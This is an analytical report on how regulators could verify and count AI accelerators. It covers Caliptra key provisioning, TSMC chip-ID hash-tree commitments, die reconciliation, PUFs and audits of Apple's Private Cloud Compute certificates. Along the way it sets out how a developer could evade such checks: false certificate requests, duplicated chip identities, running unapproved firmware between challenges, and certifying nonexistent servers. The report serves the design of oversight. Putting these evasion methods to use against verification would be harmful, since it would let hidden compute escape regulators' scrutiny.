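When the tester requests it, Caliptra's ROM reads 512 bits from the chip's own random number generator and writes them into the fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification. The tester receives only a success or failure result.

**An outside machine**, such as a hardware security module or another factory system, can generate the value and send it to the fuses. The first version of Caliptra used this method. Whoever runs the machine can keep a copy or give two chips the same value, and CHIPS Alliance tells chip vendors to consider both risks. A developer could use duplicates to hide computing power. If two chips share one identity, they need only one registry entry, and the developer can let whichever chip has done less work answer the verifier.

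The chip mixes its own random number *r* with a value *v* from outside. CHIPS Alliance does not specify the mixing function, but a sound one would make the result unpredictable to anyone who lacks either input. Suppose a developer had rigged the generator so that *r* could take only a million values. If the secret came from *r* alone, the developer could try them all on an ordinary computer and see which one produced the chip's public key. If the secret also depended on a long random *v* that the developer had never seen, this search would be infeasible.

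The combined method is therefore the most interesting of the three for an outside authority, which could supply *v* without learning the secret, because it would not know *r*. But the authority would need a way to get *v* into the chip without passing it through the developer's equipment in readable form. Caliptra's published ROM procedure covers only the on-chip method.

### The false certificate request

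Once the chip has a secret, it derives its device key. In Caliptra's documents, the name for this identity is *IDevID*, short for initial device identity. The chip puts the public half of the key into a certificate request and signs it with the private half. The tester copies the request out of the chip and forwards it to a hardware security module, which signs the certificate. Caliptra 2 does this twice, once with a conventional signature method and once with one designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

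CHIPS Alliance warns that in the first version someone in the supply chain could submit a request of their own. A dishonest employee who controls the tester's computer could make a key pair in software, put the public half into a request and sign it with the private half. The signature would be valid, because it proves only that the sender has the matching private key. The hardware security module would then certify the employee's key as belonging to a genuine chip.

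If the employee replaced a real chip's request, that chip would get a certificate that did not match its key, and a final test would probably catch the mismatch. It would be safer for the employee to let the real request through and add an extra one. The factory could detect the extra request by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips.

Caliptra 2 adds a second built-in key for this step. The chip uses it to compute a message authentication code over the request, and the hardware security module checks the code before signing. The attack fails because the tester's computer lacks the key. The chip loads this key only in the manufacturing state, so a thief can't use a finished chip to authenticate false requests.

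This protects against a packager acting alone. But like Titan's class key, this key is built into the circuit by the developer, and a foundry that extracted it could pass it to the packager. Caliptra therefore seems to need a similar assumption about collusion to OpenTitan's, although CHIPS Alliance does not state one.

A regulator gains less from the change. The hardware security module must hold the same key to check the message authentication code, so it can also produce valid codes. If the developer runs the module, only the developer can know whether a request with a valid code came from a chip or from the developer itself.

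CHIPS Alliance argues that vendors have incentives to guard against these attacks, because their customers' repairs and confidential computing depend on the vendor's certificates. This argument is persuasive when the attacker works in a factory and the vendor's reputation is at stake, but it doesn't apply when the vendor itself makes a false request to mislead a regulator.

### Who signs for whom

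In Caliptra's documents, the *vendor* is the company that has the chip made and the *owner* is the company that runs it. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers from Google and Microsoft, divides the work between vendor and owner in three scenarios.

| Step | Vendor and owner are the same | Vendor builds for an owner | Vendor sells openly |
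|---|---|---|---|
| Install the device secret | Owner's test equipment | Vendor's test equipment | Vendor's test equipment |
| Collect the certificate request | Owner | Vendor, which sends it to the owner | Vendor |
| Sign the certificate | Owner, immediately or later | Owner, when the chips arrive | Vendor |
| Condition on delivery | Owner manages the whole process | Secret installed, no certificate | Secret and certificate installed |

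For a company's in-house AI chip, the vendor and the owner are the same. The developer's equipment installs the secret, and the developer collects the certificate request and signs the certificate. A packager may supply the building and the staff, but it doesn't have to sign anything and doesn't receive a list of what the developer certified.

When a vendor builds chips for an owner, both companies have records, so a vendor that forwarded 10,000 certificate requests could contradict an owner that admitted to having only 7,000 chips. The owner could still certify invented chips, because it holds the signing key. In an open sale, by contrast, the buyer cannot make factory certificates at all. A regulator can also ask the vendor about the buyer's chips, and the vendor's interests differ at least partly from the buyer's.

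TPUs might not fit the first column perfectly. Broadcom has agreed to supply future TPUs as well as develop them. If it also ran the test equipment, it would have records like those of a vendor that builds for an owner, but Google would still sign the certificates.

Google's role may differ for TPUs in customers' own data centers. If a customer buys and operates the chips, Google is only the vendor, and the arrangement resembles an open sale. The customer could count the chips that arrive and issue its own certificates for them. If Google keeps ownership and manages the machines remotely, it remains both vendor and owner, and the customer mainly provides a building. This is inference, because Google has not explained the provisioning for either case.

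Even in the more favorable arrangement, the customer would have records only for the chips in its own building and could not use them to check the TPUs in Google's data centers.

### Field entropy and the second identity

The device secret might leak before a chip reaches its owner, and the owner can't replace it. Caliptra therefore has spare fuses for *field entropy*, random data that the owner adds after delivery. The chip mixes this into a second identity, *LDevID*, for local device identity. In simplified form,

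IDevID key = *F*(*U*)

LDevID key = *F*(*U*, *E*)

where *E* is the field entropy and *F* is a one-way derivation. A thief who copied *U* at the factory can compute the IDevID key but not the LDevID key.

When a new chip arrives, the owner has it program the field entropy and restart. The chip then presents its LDevID public key in a certificate signed with the IDevID key. The owner records the public key and from then on accepts only that key.

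The scheme is weakest when the owner registers a chip, because a thief who already has *U* can sign a certificate for a false LDevID with a signature that looks valid. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on that signature alone and to prevent remote interference during registration. An owner could do this by connecting to the chip directly in a controlled room.

Field entropy has other limits. The main specification provides two slots of 16 bytes each, while the provisioning guide divides the same 32 bytes into four. Nobody can rewrite a used slot, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. Chips that return to the supply chain for repair lose some of the protection, because an attacker there might read both *U* and *E*. No general service revokes LDevID certificates, so owners should keep their own list of valid ones. Field entropy is also optional, and a chip without it still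 has an LDevID, though one no safer than its IDevID.

Field entropy protects an owner from the factory, but it does little for a regulator when the owner is the developer, because the developer may know both *U* and *E*. The developer can also change a chip's LDevID by filling another slot. A regulator that had recorded only the old LDevID might then mistake the chip for a new one, or think the old chip was gone. The regulator should also record the IDevID public key, which stays the same as long as the chip's secret does.

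### Where an outside signer could fit

Neither project gives a regulator a role, so the possibilities that follow are inferences from steps that exist for other purposes.

The simplest change would be to take the scenario in which a vendor builds for an owner and replace the owner with an independent authority. The factory would send certificate requests to the authority, which would sign them. Caliptra already permits a delay between request and signature, so the authority would not need a machine on the factory floor. But the requests would pass through the developer's equipment, and the developer could send false ones with valid authentication codes. The authority would therefore need its own witness at the point where the request leaves the chip.

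The authority could also certify chips after delivery. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs, is drafting a standard that lets one chip carry certificates from several organizations. Contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom have worked on it, though several sections of the draft are still placeholders. A data-center operator could certify a chip alongside its vendor, and a customer renting the machine could add a third certificate. Each verifier asks for the certificate it trusts.

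CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies the draft to Caliptra. Slot 0 holds the vendor's certificate and is permanent. Slot 2 is for the owner, slot 3 is for a tenant, and slot 1 is unused. A regulator could act as the tenant with little or no change to the design, or the project could give the regulator slot 1. Writing to a slot requires a credential that belongs to that slot's organization, which should stop other parties from replacing the regulator's certificate.

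The process also improves on the factory's certificate request. The regulator sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns its request inside a signed envelope that contains the number. The signature traces back to a certificate already on the chip, so a laptop with a newly made key can't produce it. But the first such certificate comes from the vendor. The Open Compute Project acknowledges that a new certificate relies on the vendor's at the moment of issue, though not afterward. A regulator that worked only over the network would therefore certify a nonexistent chip if Google, as the vendor, had created a certificate for it.

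An inspector could reduce this risk by connecting trusted equipment directly to each chip before it is installed in a server, and certifying only chips that respond in the inspector's presence. During the same visit, the inspector could add field entropy, using a random value that the developer never sees. A stolen copy of *U* would then no longer be enough to compute the LDevID key. This protection depends on the firmware that writes the fuses, since malicious firmware could store or transmit the value.

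A regulator would also have to choose which key to certify. LDevID stays the same through software updates, but Caliptra also derives keys from its firmware, as Titan does. Certifying one of those keys would give the regulator some influence over updates. Google could still install a new version, but the chip could not present a valid certificate from the regulator until the regulator had approved that version.

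A developer could evade this control by running unapproved firmware between challenges, because restoring the old firmware brings back the old key and makes the certificate work again. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times would make that harder. The key also depends only on Caliptra's own firmware, so if the software that reads a usage meter runs elsewhere on the accelerator, the regulator would have to check that software's measurement separately.

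Caliptra also has a stricter mechanism, which requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware. If the fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's public key, the chip won't start firmware without that owner's signature. An authority that held the owner's signing key could therefore block an update. A cloud company would probably resist this, since a slow approval could leave its whole fleet exposed to a known vulnerability.

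None of these steps would reveal chips that the developer never presented to the authority. Caliptra calculates the certificates' serial numbers from the public keys, so a missing certificate leaves no gap in a sequence. The fuses also have room for a manufacturer's serial number, which a vendor could assign in order, but the vendor chooses that number. The authority would need a count from someone who had handled all the chips to find out whether any were missing.

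## What TSMC's production records could prove

TSMC is the obvious company to ask for a count of TPUs, because it makes the silicon for both eighth-generation chips and doesn't run them. It could help a verifier by recording which chips exist, or by installing or certifying their keys. Recording chips is mostly bookkeeping and exposes no secrets. Handling keys would let TSMC deceive the verifier in some of the same ways that make Google's control of the keys a problem.

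### The number on each die

Many processors carry an *electronic chip ID*, a number stored in one-time fuses that identifies a single die. It typically contains the die's wafer lot, wafer, position on the wafer and test program version, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. Testers write some of the bits at the wafer test and others after packaging. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the testing standard IEEE 1149.1-2013 defines a register for the ID, and chipmakers can extend that register with details such as speed grade.

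An inspector can read the ID by connecting an adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Changing the ID is much harder. A blown fuse stays blown, so someone with electrical access could turn 0101 into 0111 but never into 0011. Writing an arbitrary number would mean opening the package and editing the circuit with a focused ion beam. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) describes chip IDs as susceptible to tampering, but editing thousands of chips with an ion beam would be very laborious.

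A chip that protects a secret has to close most of its test connections before it enters service, as Caliptra does. For an inspector to read the ID register through the test pins, the developer would need to leave that register readable while closing the rest. This should be technically easy, but the inspector would depend on the developer choosing to do it.

### A commitment to the list

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, proposes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs. If an insider working with smugglers erased diverted chips from TSMC's database, the published fingerprint would expose the change. The proposal is also meant to help inspectors looking for secret data centers, who would need to know how many chips exist to tell whether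 any were missing.

The fingerprint comes from a *hash function* *H*, which turns any data into a short value. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. Suppose TSMC has made four chips, with IDs *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. It hashes each ID, then hashes the results in pairs:

*h*₁ = *H*(*A*), *h*₂ = *H*(*B*), *h*₃ = *H*(*C*), *h*₄ = *H*(*D*)

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

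root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

This structure is a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, and TSMC would publish only the root. If an inspector later found chip *C* in a data center, TSMC could prove that the chip was on the list by handing over *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The inspector would hash *C*, combine the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and compare the answer with the published root. To prove that one chip was on a list of a million, TSMC would need to hand over only about 20 values.

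If an insider replaces *C* with another number *X*, then *h*₃ changes, and so do *h*₃₄ and the root. An auditor who recalculates the root from the altered database will see that it no longer matches the original root.

The list also has to grow. Suppose TSMC had published *h*₁₂ as its root when only *A* and *B* existed. After publishing the larger root, it could reveal *h*₃₄, and anyone could confirm that the new list contained the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates that Cankaya takes as a model, relies on such proofs. Apple keeps a hardware ledger for its Private Cloud Compute servers.

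But suppose TSMC also made a fifth chip, *E*, and never entered it. The root for the other four is still valid, and no calculation will reveal that *E* exists. The omission can be discovered only if an inspector finds the chip itself, because TSMC then can't produce values that connect *E* to the root. If the list is sorted by ID, TSMC could even prove that *E* isn't on it by showing two neighboring entries whose IDs fall on either side of *E*'s. But inspectors would probably never get to test a chip in a secret data center.

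Cankaya considers a false original list a "somewhat contrived" threat, because someone would have had to order secret chips before governments wanted them and pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is persuasive for chips TSMC has already made, but less so for chips made once a reporting rule is expected, when a developer has a motive to hide some and time to plan. The commitment is therefore more useful the earlier TSMC makes it, which is also Cankaya's view.

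The simple version of the tree has a privacy flaw because chip IDs are easy to guess. A lot of 25 wafers with 60 dies each has only 1,500 possible IDs, so an inspector who received *h*₄ could hash them all and discover *D*. TSMC could prevent this by adding a private random number to each ID before hashing it. The same precaution would improve the tracking system in *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), which stores a hash of each chip's ID. That system also records every transfer between companies, which TSMC's list alone would not.

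### Whether the list exists

Cankaya has not seen the list but infers that it exists, arguing that the standard is more than ten years old and that a foundry needs such IDs to trace manufacturing faults. Cankaya writes "most definitely" in the title but "in all likelihood" in the text.

It is reasonable to infer that TSMC keeps records of individual dies. Its annual report for 2025 describes a process management chain "from wafer to die" that extends into its packaging plants, and this chain would be hard to run without such records. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, the company also holds a security certification that covers wafer production, storage, shipment, scrap and testing. But neither document confirms that TSMC has an ID for every AI chip or specifies how long it keeps these IDs.

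Cankaya also writes that all modern processors have these IDs. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls the concept "far from universal" but says it is more common in complex processors, which TPUs are. Google does not appear to have said whether TPUs carry a readable ID.

Another assumption is that testers write the ID while the die is still at the fab, but they may work elsewhere. BSI's *Amkor Taiwan* (2025), a certificate from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, covers wafer testing at a packaging company's sites. If a contractor like that wrote the IDs, TSMC might know only how many wafers it had shipped and how many dies were on each. Those counts would still be useful, because they set an upper limit on the number of chips.

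### From dies to packages

TSMC would count dies, but a regulator wants to count finished accelerators. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy describe Ironwood as the first TPU with two compute dies, so each finished Ironwood chip should use up two entries on the list. The following invented figures show how a regulator could compare TSMC's records with Google's.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Compute dies that passed the wafer test | 200,000 |
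| Packages expected, at two dies each | 100,000 |
| Packages lost during assembly and final test, with documents | 2,000 |
| Packages that should exist | 98,000 |
| Packages in the developer's registry | 97,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,000 |

The missing 1,000 packages could be in a secret data center, but there are many more ordinary possibilities. Some dies may be in storage, waiting for memory or for space on a packaging line. Engineers may have kept packages as samples or destroyed them in reliability tests. A shipment might have left one contractor in December and reached the next in January, so the two companies' annual totals would differ even though both are correct. Ironwood also has circuits for repairing faulty logic, so the number of good dies may depend on whether testers count before or after the repair.

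A regulator would have to decide how large a gap is worth pursuing. An Ironwood chip can perform at most about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At that rate, a thousand of them would take about 250 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. If the same gap appeared in ten production runs, the 10,000 missing chips could reach the threshold in about 25 days. A 1 percent discrepancy is therefore tolerable once, but not if it recurs in the same direction.

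Rejected dies may matter more than the unexplained packages. Suppose the 200,000 good dies came from 4,000 wafers with 60 dies each, so that 40,000 of the 240,000 dies failed. If one in twenty of those failures actually worked, someone could build another 1,000 accelerators without changing any number in the table. Developers usually help decide what counts as a pass, so a regulator would want to see the raw test results and have someone witness the rejects being destroyed.

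Outside evaluators already enter foundries to check related procedures. In March 2025, the German agency BSI certified a site of UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, for wafer production, wafer testing and the destruction of scrap, after an evaluation by TÜV Informationstechnik (BSI, 2025). This sort of certificate covers how a site protects and handles its products. It doesn't involve reconciling one customer's numbers, but it shows that a foundry will let inspectors in when its customers value the result.

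Even a perfect count would not show where the chips are. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reports TSMC's warning that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how others use the products that contain its silicon. TSMC gave the warning after its AI silicon was found to have reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

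### Binding the number to a key

A chip ID helps an inspector who is holding the chip, but anyone who has read the ID can repeat it. A verifier checking the chip over a network therefore needs a signature from the device key.

The two are most useful together. Google's Titan chips have both, with a serial number that is "unique but not secret", according to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. TSMC could tie the two together by making each entry in its hash tree

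*h* = *H*(ID, *P*, *r*)

where *P* is the chip's public key and *r* is the private random number that prevents guessing. Once the root was public, a developer could no longer certify a new key under an old chip's ID without creating a mismatch. That would close one way of cheating a location check.

The entry is only reliable if ID and *P* came from the same die. As with Caliptra's certificate requests, a signature can't prove this, so someone trustworthy has to control the tester that reads both. The two values appear at different times, because Caliptra's device secret comes after the wafer test. CHIPS Alliance uses the final test as its example but lets the chip's designer choose the stage. TSMC would probably have to publish the IDs first and add the public keys later. Unless TSMC ran the final test itself, it would be recording keys sent by a packager or the developer.

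### Keys from a foundry

TSMC does not seem to offer key installation as a service. Its public overview lists packaging, mask making, online design tools and prototyping. TSMC's partners license circuit blocks that developers can put into their chips. One partner, eMemory, makes fuse memory that, according to Design & Reuse, supports device authentication and key management and is widely adopted in AI chips. A block like this can store a chip's secret, but someone still has to run the provisioning and sign the certificates.

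Other companies install keys in factories. Microchip offers provisioning with equipment in its own factories, but sells the chips under its own name. A German certificate, now expired, covered a wafer-test site that did "pre-personalisation" (BSI, 2023), which presumably means writing the first data unique to each chip. Quality varies, and Rambus warns that contract manufacturers' test equipment handles keys without encryption, though Rambus sells a product to fix this and may be describing the worst cases.

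A foundry would not have to write the secret if the chip could derive one from its own imperfections. The masks give every die the same circuit, but individual transistors come out slightly different. A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, is a circuit that turns these differences into bits. For example, a memory cell may tend to settle at 0 or at 1 when the power comes on, depending on which of its transistors is a little stronger. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) describes the variation as unpredictable and uncontrollable, which is why it can identify an individual chip.

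Heat and age make some of the cells unreliable, so the chip needs error correction. A toy version uses three cells to protect one key bit:

1. On first use the cells read 010, and the chip wants to store the key bit 1, which it writes three times as 111.
2. It compares the two strings position by position, noting 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result, 101, is the *helper data*, and the chip saves it in ordinary memory.
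3. A year later one cell has flipped and the reading is 011. Comparing this with the helper data gives 110.
4. The majority of those bits are 1, so the chip recovers the key bit correctly.

A thief who reads the helper data learns nothing about the key bit if the cells are random, because 101 is equally likely to have come from cells reading 101 and a key bit of 0. Real designs use many more cells and better codes. Design & Reuse describes one for TSMC's 12-nanometer process that combines a PUF from Crypto Quantique with fuses from Attopsemi for the helper data. Yole Group's *eMemory's Security-Enhanced OTP IP Qualified on TSMC N6 Process* describes another for TSMC's 6-nanometer process.

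A secret from a PUF, like the one a Titan chip generates for itself, never reaches a contractor's machine. *Fuse attestation to secure the provisioning of secret keys* (Gotze, Iovino and Li, 2014), an Intel patent, describes using a PUF to protect other keys during manufacture. But a hidden test mode could still read out the PUF's cells, and someone still has to sign the certificates and keep the registry.

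TSMC could sign those certificates without learning any secrets. It could then certify a chip that doesn't exist, but it couldn't sign as an existing one.

### TSMC as a witness

TSMC's strongest qualification is that it sees every wafer it makes and has no training runs of its own to hide. It also had 69.9 percent of the global foundry market by revenue in 2025, compared with 7.2 percent for second-place Samsung, according to Focus Taiwan. Its records could therefore cover most of the world's advanced AI chips, though they would miss some TPUs if Google also uses Samsung, as it reportedly plans to.

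TSMC's customers are the main reason to doubt that it would cooperate. The ten largest supplied 76 percent of its revenue in 2024, and two that it does not name supplied 19 and 17 percent in 2025. TSMC might lose a great deal of business if it exposed a customer's hidden chips, but large customers have few alternatives. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* describes even Apple competing for space in TSMC's factories. Google would probably suffer more than TSMC if the two stopped working together. Confidentiality is the likelier obstacle, since TSMC promises to restrict each customer's production data to authorized staff. A published root would not reveal a customer's volumes, but a count given to a regulator would, so TSMC would need the customer's consent or a legal order to provide one.

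Insiders are a proven danger. In July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees in a trade secrets case, leaving them with prison sentences of ten and six years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). One of them had used an unsuspecting colleague's password to enter TSMC's systems for about a year, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Ten days before the ruling, prosecutors announced that they had indicted a former manager over an alleged attempt to pass core technology to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026).

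Because these cases involve copying information, they are a stronger argument against giving TSMC keys than against having it keep a list. Someone who photographs a list of chip IDs can't forge anything with it, and if someone alters the list, it will no longer match the published root. But if someone stole a device secret or certificate-signing key, TSMC's records would look the same as before.

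Governments could also pressure TSMC, whose 2024 annual report lists tariffs and export controls among the risks it cannot control. This might help a US regulator examining Google, because TSMC would have reason to cooperate. But in an agreement between the United States and China, either side could suspect the other of influencing the count. Cankaya presents TSMC's record as requiring trust in neither country, which seems optimistic given how exposed the company is to both.

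TSMC also knows less about its dies after the wafer leaves. When it does the packaging itself, it can follow a die into a finished chip. If Intel packages a TPU, TSMC knows only that it shipped the dies, and the regulator needs Intel's records too. Using both sets of records makes the count more work but harder to falsify, because the two companies' records would have to match. Cloud companies want better tracking for their own reasons. According to *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), engineers from Google and Microsoft argued at a January 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* set out to plan work as far ahead as 2029, so a shared system is probably some years off.

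Chip-security researchers often treat the foundry as a potential threat. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) names it as a possible source of cloned and surplus chips, and OpenTitan and Caliptra are designed to keep secrets from it. To deal with surplus chips, *Quantifiable Assurance* describes keeping each chip locked until it completes an authentication protocol. But if the developer controls the unlocking, only the developer gets a reliable count of the chips.

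The foundry could also alter the circuit, which is harder to guard against. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for verification that relies on features inside AI chips. Comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design might expose such a change, but the paper classes this as an open research problem. At the NIST workshop, IBM's Effendi Leobandung presented a non-destructive method for detecting tampering during fabrication, though it would presumably need access to the foundry's measurements. An altered circuit could make a chip's signatures worthless, but it would not change the number of wafers TSMC had processed.

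## Outside checks on Apple's Private Cloud Compute certificates

A verifier could use a wafer count to learn how many chips exist, but not whether the certificates for those chips were issued honestly. Like Google, Apple designs the chips in its AI servers, operates the servers and signs the certificates. But Apple allows some outside scrutiny of how it issues those certificates, which Google is not known to do for TPUs.

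Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even its own staff, can see the data in a request. The phone checks the certificates of the servers it sends a request to and encrypts the request to those servers' keys, so a false certificate could expose private data directly. The servers it has checked can then check other servers' attestations on its behalf, according to the contents list of Apple's security guide that ConductAtlas reproduces. In Google's similar service, other Google systems check the TPU servers for the phone. In June 2026, Apple began running part of PCC on Google Cloud, where Apple is the outsider and has to decide how far to trust Google's hardware.

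### From the factory to the signing ceremony

PCC originally ran only on servers built around Apple's own chips. Each chip has a security processor called the Secure Enclave and a unique value, the UID, that serves as its device secret. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 essay that introduced the service, the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt users' requests.

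At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Anyone adding a spying component during shipment would have to get past the switch and leave the circuit board looking the same as in the images. The images probably would not reveal a change inside a chip, because its circuits are too small and too deeply buried.

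Before a server can receive a certificate at the data center, several Apple teams cross-check information from independent sources to confirm that the server is in the same state as when it left the factory. Google registers a Titan chip much earlier, while it is still in the packager's plant. Apple's later timing would let an outside inspector examine a finished server where it will operate, but the inspector would have to rely on factory records for anything no longer visible.

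Apple signs the certificates in a ceremony that can cover thousands of servers at once. Staff from three separate teams must take part. They first confirm that they have an approved version of the *toolkit*, a program that automates most of the ceremony. Every server must pass five checks that the toolkit runs. Apple then sends signing requests to a certificate authority whose hardware security modules stay offline.

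In one check, the toolkit requests measurements of the server's running software and compares them with the approved values in Apple's *transparency log*, a public list of software releases from which Apple can't remove an entry without detection. Apple's stated requirements suggest that the other checks cover whether Apple has a chain of custody for the hardware, whether the chip is authentic and untampered Apple silicon, and whether the server's configuration meets Apple's published security policies.

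The toolkit can also run one check on one server and list the web addresses it queried. An auditor can repeat those queries by hand to confirm that the toolkit does what Apple claims. But the answers presumably come from Apple's own databases, so repeating a query would not expose a false record.

Another control confirms that the hardware security modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. Apple does not explain how this works, but a counter inside each module would be enough. If a module's counter reads 12,000 at the end of the March ceremony and 12,005 at the start of the April ceremony, someone has signed five certificates in between. However, a counter covers only its own module. Companies often keep backup copies of important signing keys, and certificates signed on a backup module would show up only on that module's counter.

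### What Ernst & Young examined

Apple commissions the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to audit the provisioning process. EY signed a SOC 3 report on June 25, 2026, covering May 2025 to April 2026. SOC 3 is a standard American type of audit report on a company's internal controls. Apple's management asserted that its controls had worked, and EY tested that assertion.

EY concluded that the controls were effective throughout the year and provided "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments. Those commitments include the three-team rule, the requirement that every server pass every check, and the control on the hardware security modules. EY's conclusion is considerably better evidence than a regulator has about Titan, for which comparable claims rest on Google's own description.

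Apple publishes a report each quarter covering the previous twelve months, so each month should eventually fall within four reports. EY signed the first report in February 2026, six months after the audited year had ended, but needed only eight weeks for the report on the year to April 2026.

Some of the servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, whose physical security EY did not examine. Apple expects these companies to control entry and record access points on camera, and it reviews their own audit reports once a year. EY also gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program or on the integrity of its AI services. Excluding the integrity of the AI services would matter for usage reports, because a server with a properly issued certificate can still give false information about what it has computed.

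EY also lists ways good controls can fail, including vulnerabilities that a component's manufacturer or developer designed into it. Auditors routinely include such warnings, but a regulator examining Apple would have to take this one seriously because Apple designed the chip.

EY wrote the report for Apple, members of Apple's security research program and Apple's business customers. Other people may read it only if they agree not to rely on it, and EY accepts no duty toward them. A government could hold EY to its conclusions only if it had its own contract with EY or a law gave it that right.

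EY does not publish how many certificates it examined. If it examined a random sample of *n*, and a fraction *f* of all certificates were improper in a way the auditor could recognize, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An auditor who sampled 60 certificates would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing a problem that affected 5 percent of all certificates. If only 10 certificates in 10,000 were improper, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Sampling is therefore useful for checking whether staff follow the procedure, but it is likely to miss a few deliberate exceptions.

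A few false servers may be tolerable for Apple's purposes. Phones encrypt each request for only a small subset of the servers, and the system that chooses the subset is not given the user's identity. Ten false servers would receive only a small share of requests and could not be used to single out a particular person. A regulator adding up computing power could also tolerate ten missing machines, but a hidden cluster of thousands would be a serious failure that an audit of certificates would not find.

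### The third-party observer

In the 2024 essay, Apple also says that "a third-party observer not affiliated with Apple" monitors the process while Apple's teams revalidate the servers. Apple does not name the observer, which could be EY or another firm, and does not publish any findings from this role.

EY, the auditor, gives a public opinion on a whole year of controls. An observer present while the teams work might notice a skipped step or a strange explanation that never reaches the records an auditor reads later. But if the observer reports only to Apple, outsiders learn nothing from those observations.

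To connect a certificate to a real machine, an observer would need to follow at least some servers through both revalidation and the certificate ceremony. The certificate authority's facilities are in some of Apple's own data centers, while the servers may be in rented buildings elsewhere in the world. An observer at a ceremony for 3,000 servers would mostly see lines on a screen. One who stood beside the servers during revalidation could confirm that they exist, but might not see which keys Apple later certified.

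Neither the observer nor EY appears to have any power to block a certificate. Apple describes the ceremony's quorum as members of three Apple teams, so none of them are independent of the company being checked. If the rule requires someone from each team, Apple could fairly easily give an outsider a veto by replacing one team with an outside body. For the veto to mean much, the outsider would need to control part of the signing key. Otherwise Apple could change the rule and continue without them.

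### If Apple wanted to cheat

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a paper on what outsiders can verify about PCC, sets out the usual test for accepting a server's workload *B*:

*A*(*B*) = VerifyAttestation(*m*(*B*)) and *m*(*B*) ∈ *L*

Here *m*(*B*) is the measurement of the software and *L* is the transparency log. The signature on the measurement must be valid, and the measurement must appear in the log.

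The second condition is useless if the first one fails. Suppose Apple generated a key on an ordinary computer and certified it as belonging to a PCC server. The computer could copy an approved measurement from the public log and sign it while running different software. Phones would accept the signed measurement, and the published software's protections would not apply to any requests they sent to that computer.

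| What Apple might do | What an observer could notice | What an audit could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certify an ordinary computer during a ceremony | That no server exists, but only by looking for it | A conflict between records, if the sample includes that computer |
| Sign outside a ceremony with the usual module | An unexplained rise in the module's count | The same rise, if the auditor inspects the counts |
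| Sign with a hidden copy of the key | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Design a way to extract keys from the chip | Nothing | Nothing, because EY does not examine the chip's design |
| Run servers without any certificate | Nothing during a ceremony | Nothing, because these servers never enter the process |

The audit still makes cheating harder. To get a false server through a ceremony, Apple would have to deceive or recruit people on three teams, invent a manufacturing history and give the auditor false records. Each step adds a person who might talk or a record that might later contradict another. Apple's management also signs an assertion about the controls, which would be awkward to explain if the fraud came out. These deterrents are probably strong for a consumer privacy service, where a scandal would hurt Apple far more than secretly reading some requests could benefit it. They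 would be weaker if the hidden activity were a valuable training run that only a few people knew about.

Outside researchers provide another check, mainly on software. Apple publishes the programs that run on PCC, some of their source code, and tools for running a virtual server on a Mac. Researchers cannot compile the source code to confirm that it produces the exact programs Apple ships. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, also tested the live service from Apple devices. They found that its servers skipped a signature check on users' access credentials, although the check is in the published source code. The study shows that outsiders can catch a discrepancy between a live system and its documentation, but only where their own devices interact with the system. They cannot check a signing ceremony this way, because no phone takes part in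 one.

### Apple as the outsider on Google Cloud

The expansion to Google Cloud makes Apple somewhat like a regulator, because Google owns the buildings and operates the machines, while Apple has to decide whether they are safe enough for its users' data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and Google's Titan chips.

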